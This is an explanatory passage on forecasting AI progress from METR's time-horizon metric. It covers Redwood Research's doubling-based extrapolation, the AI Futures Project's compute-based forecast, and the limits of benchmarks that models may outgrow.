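Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do. They extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that horizons double every 170 days and calculated that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. That requires between eight and nine doublings, which would take less than three years if each took four months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, combines this approach with Cotra's. It forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, and it estimates how much effective compute that will take by using time horizons where Cotra used the brain. In August 2026 it moved its forecast slightly earlier. Unlike the evolution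 anchor, these methods can be checked against new models every few months, but they depend on tests that may become too easy for models. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a month of work is about ten times that.
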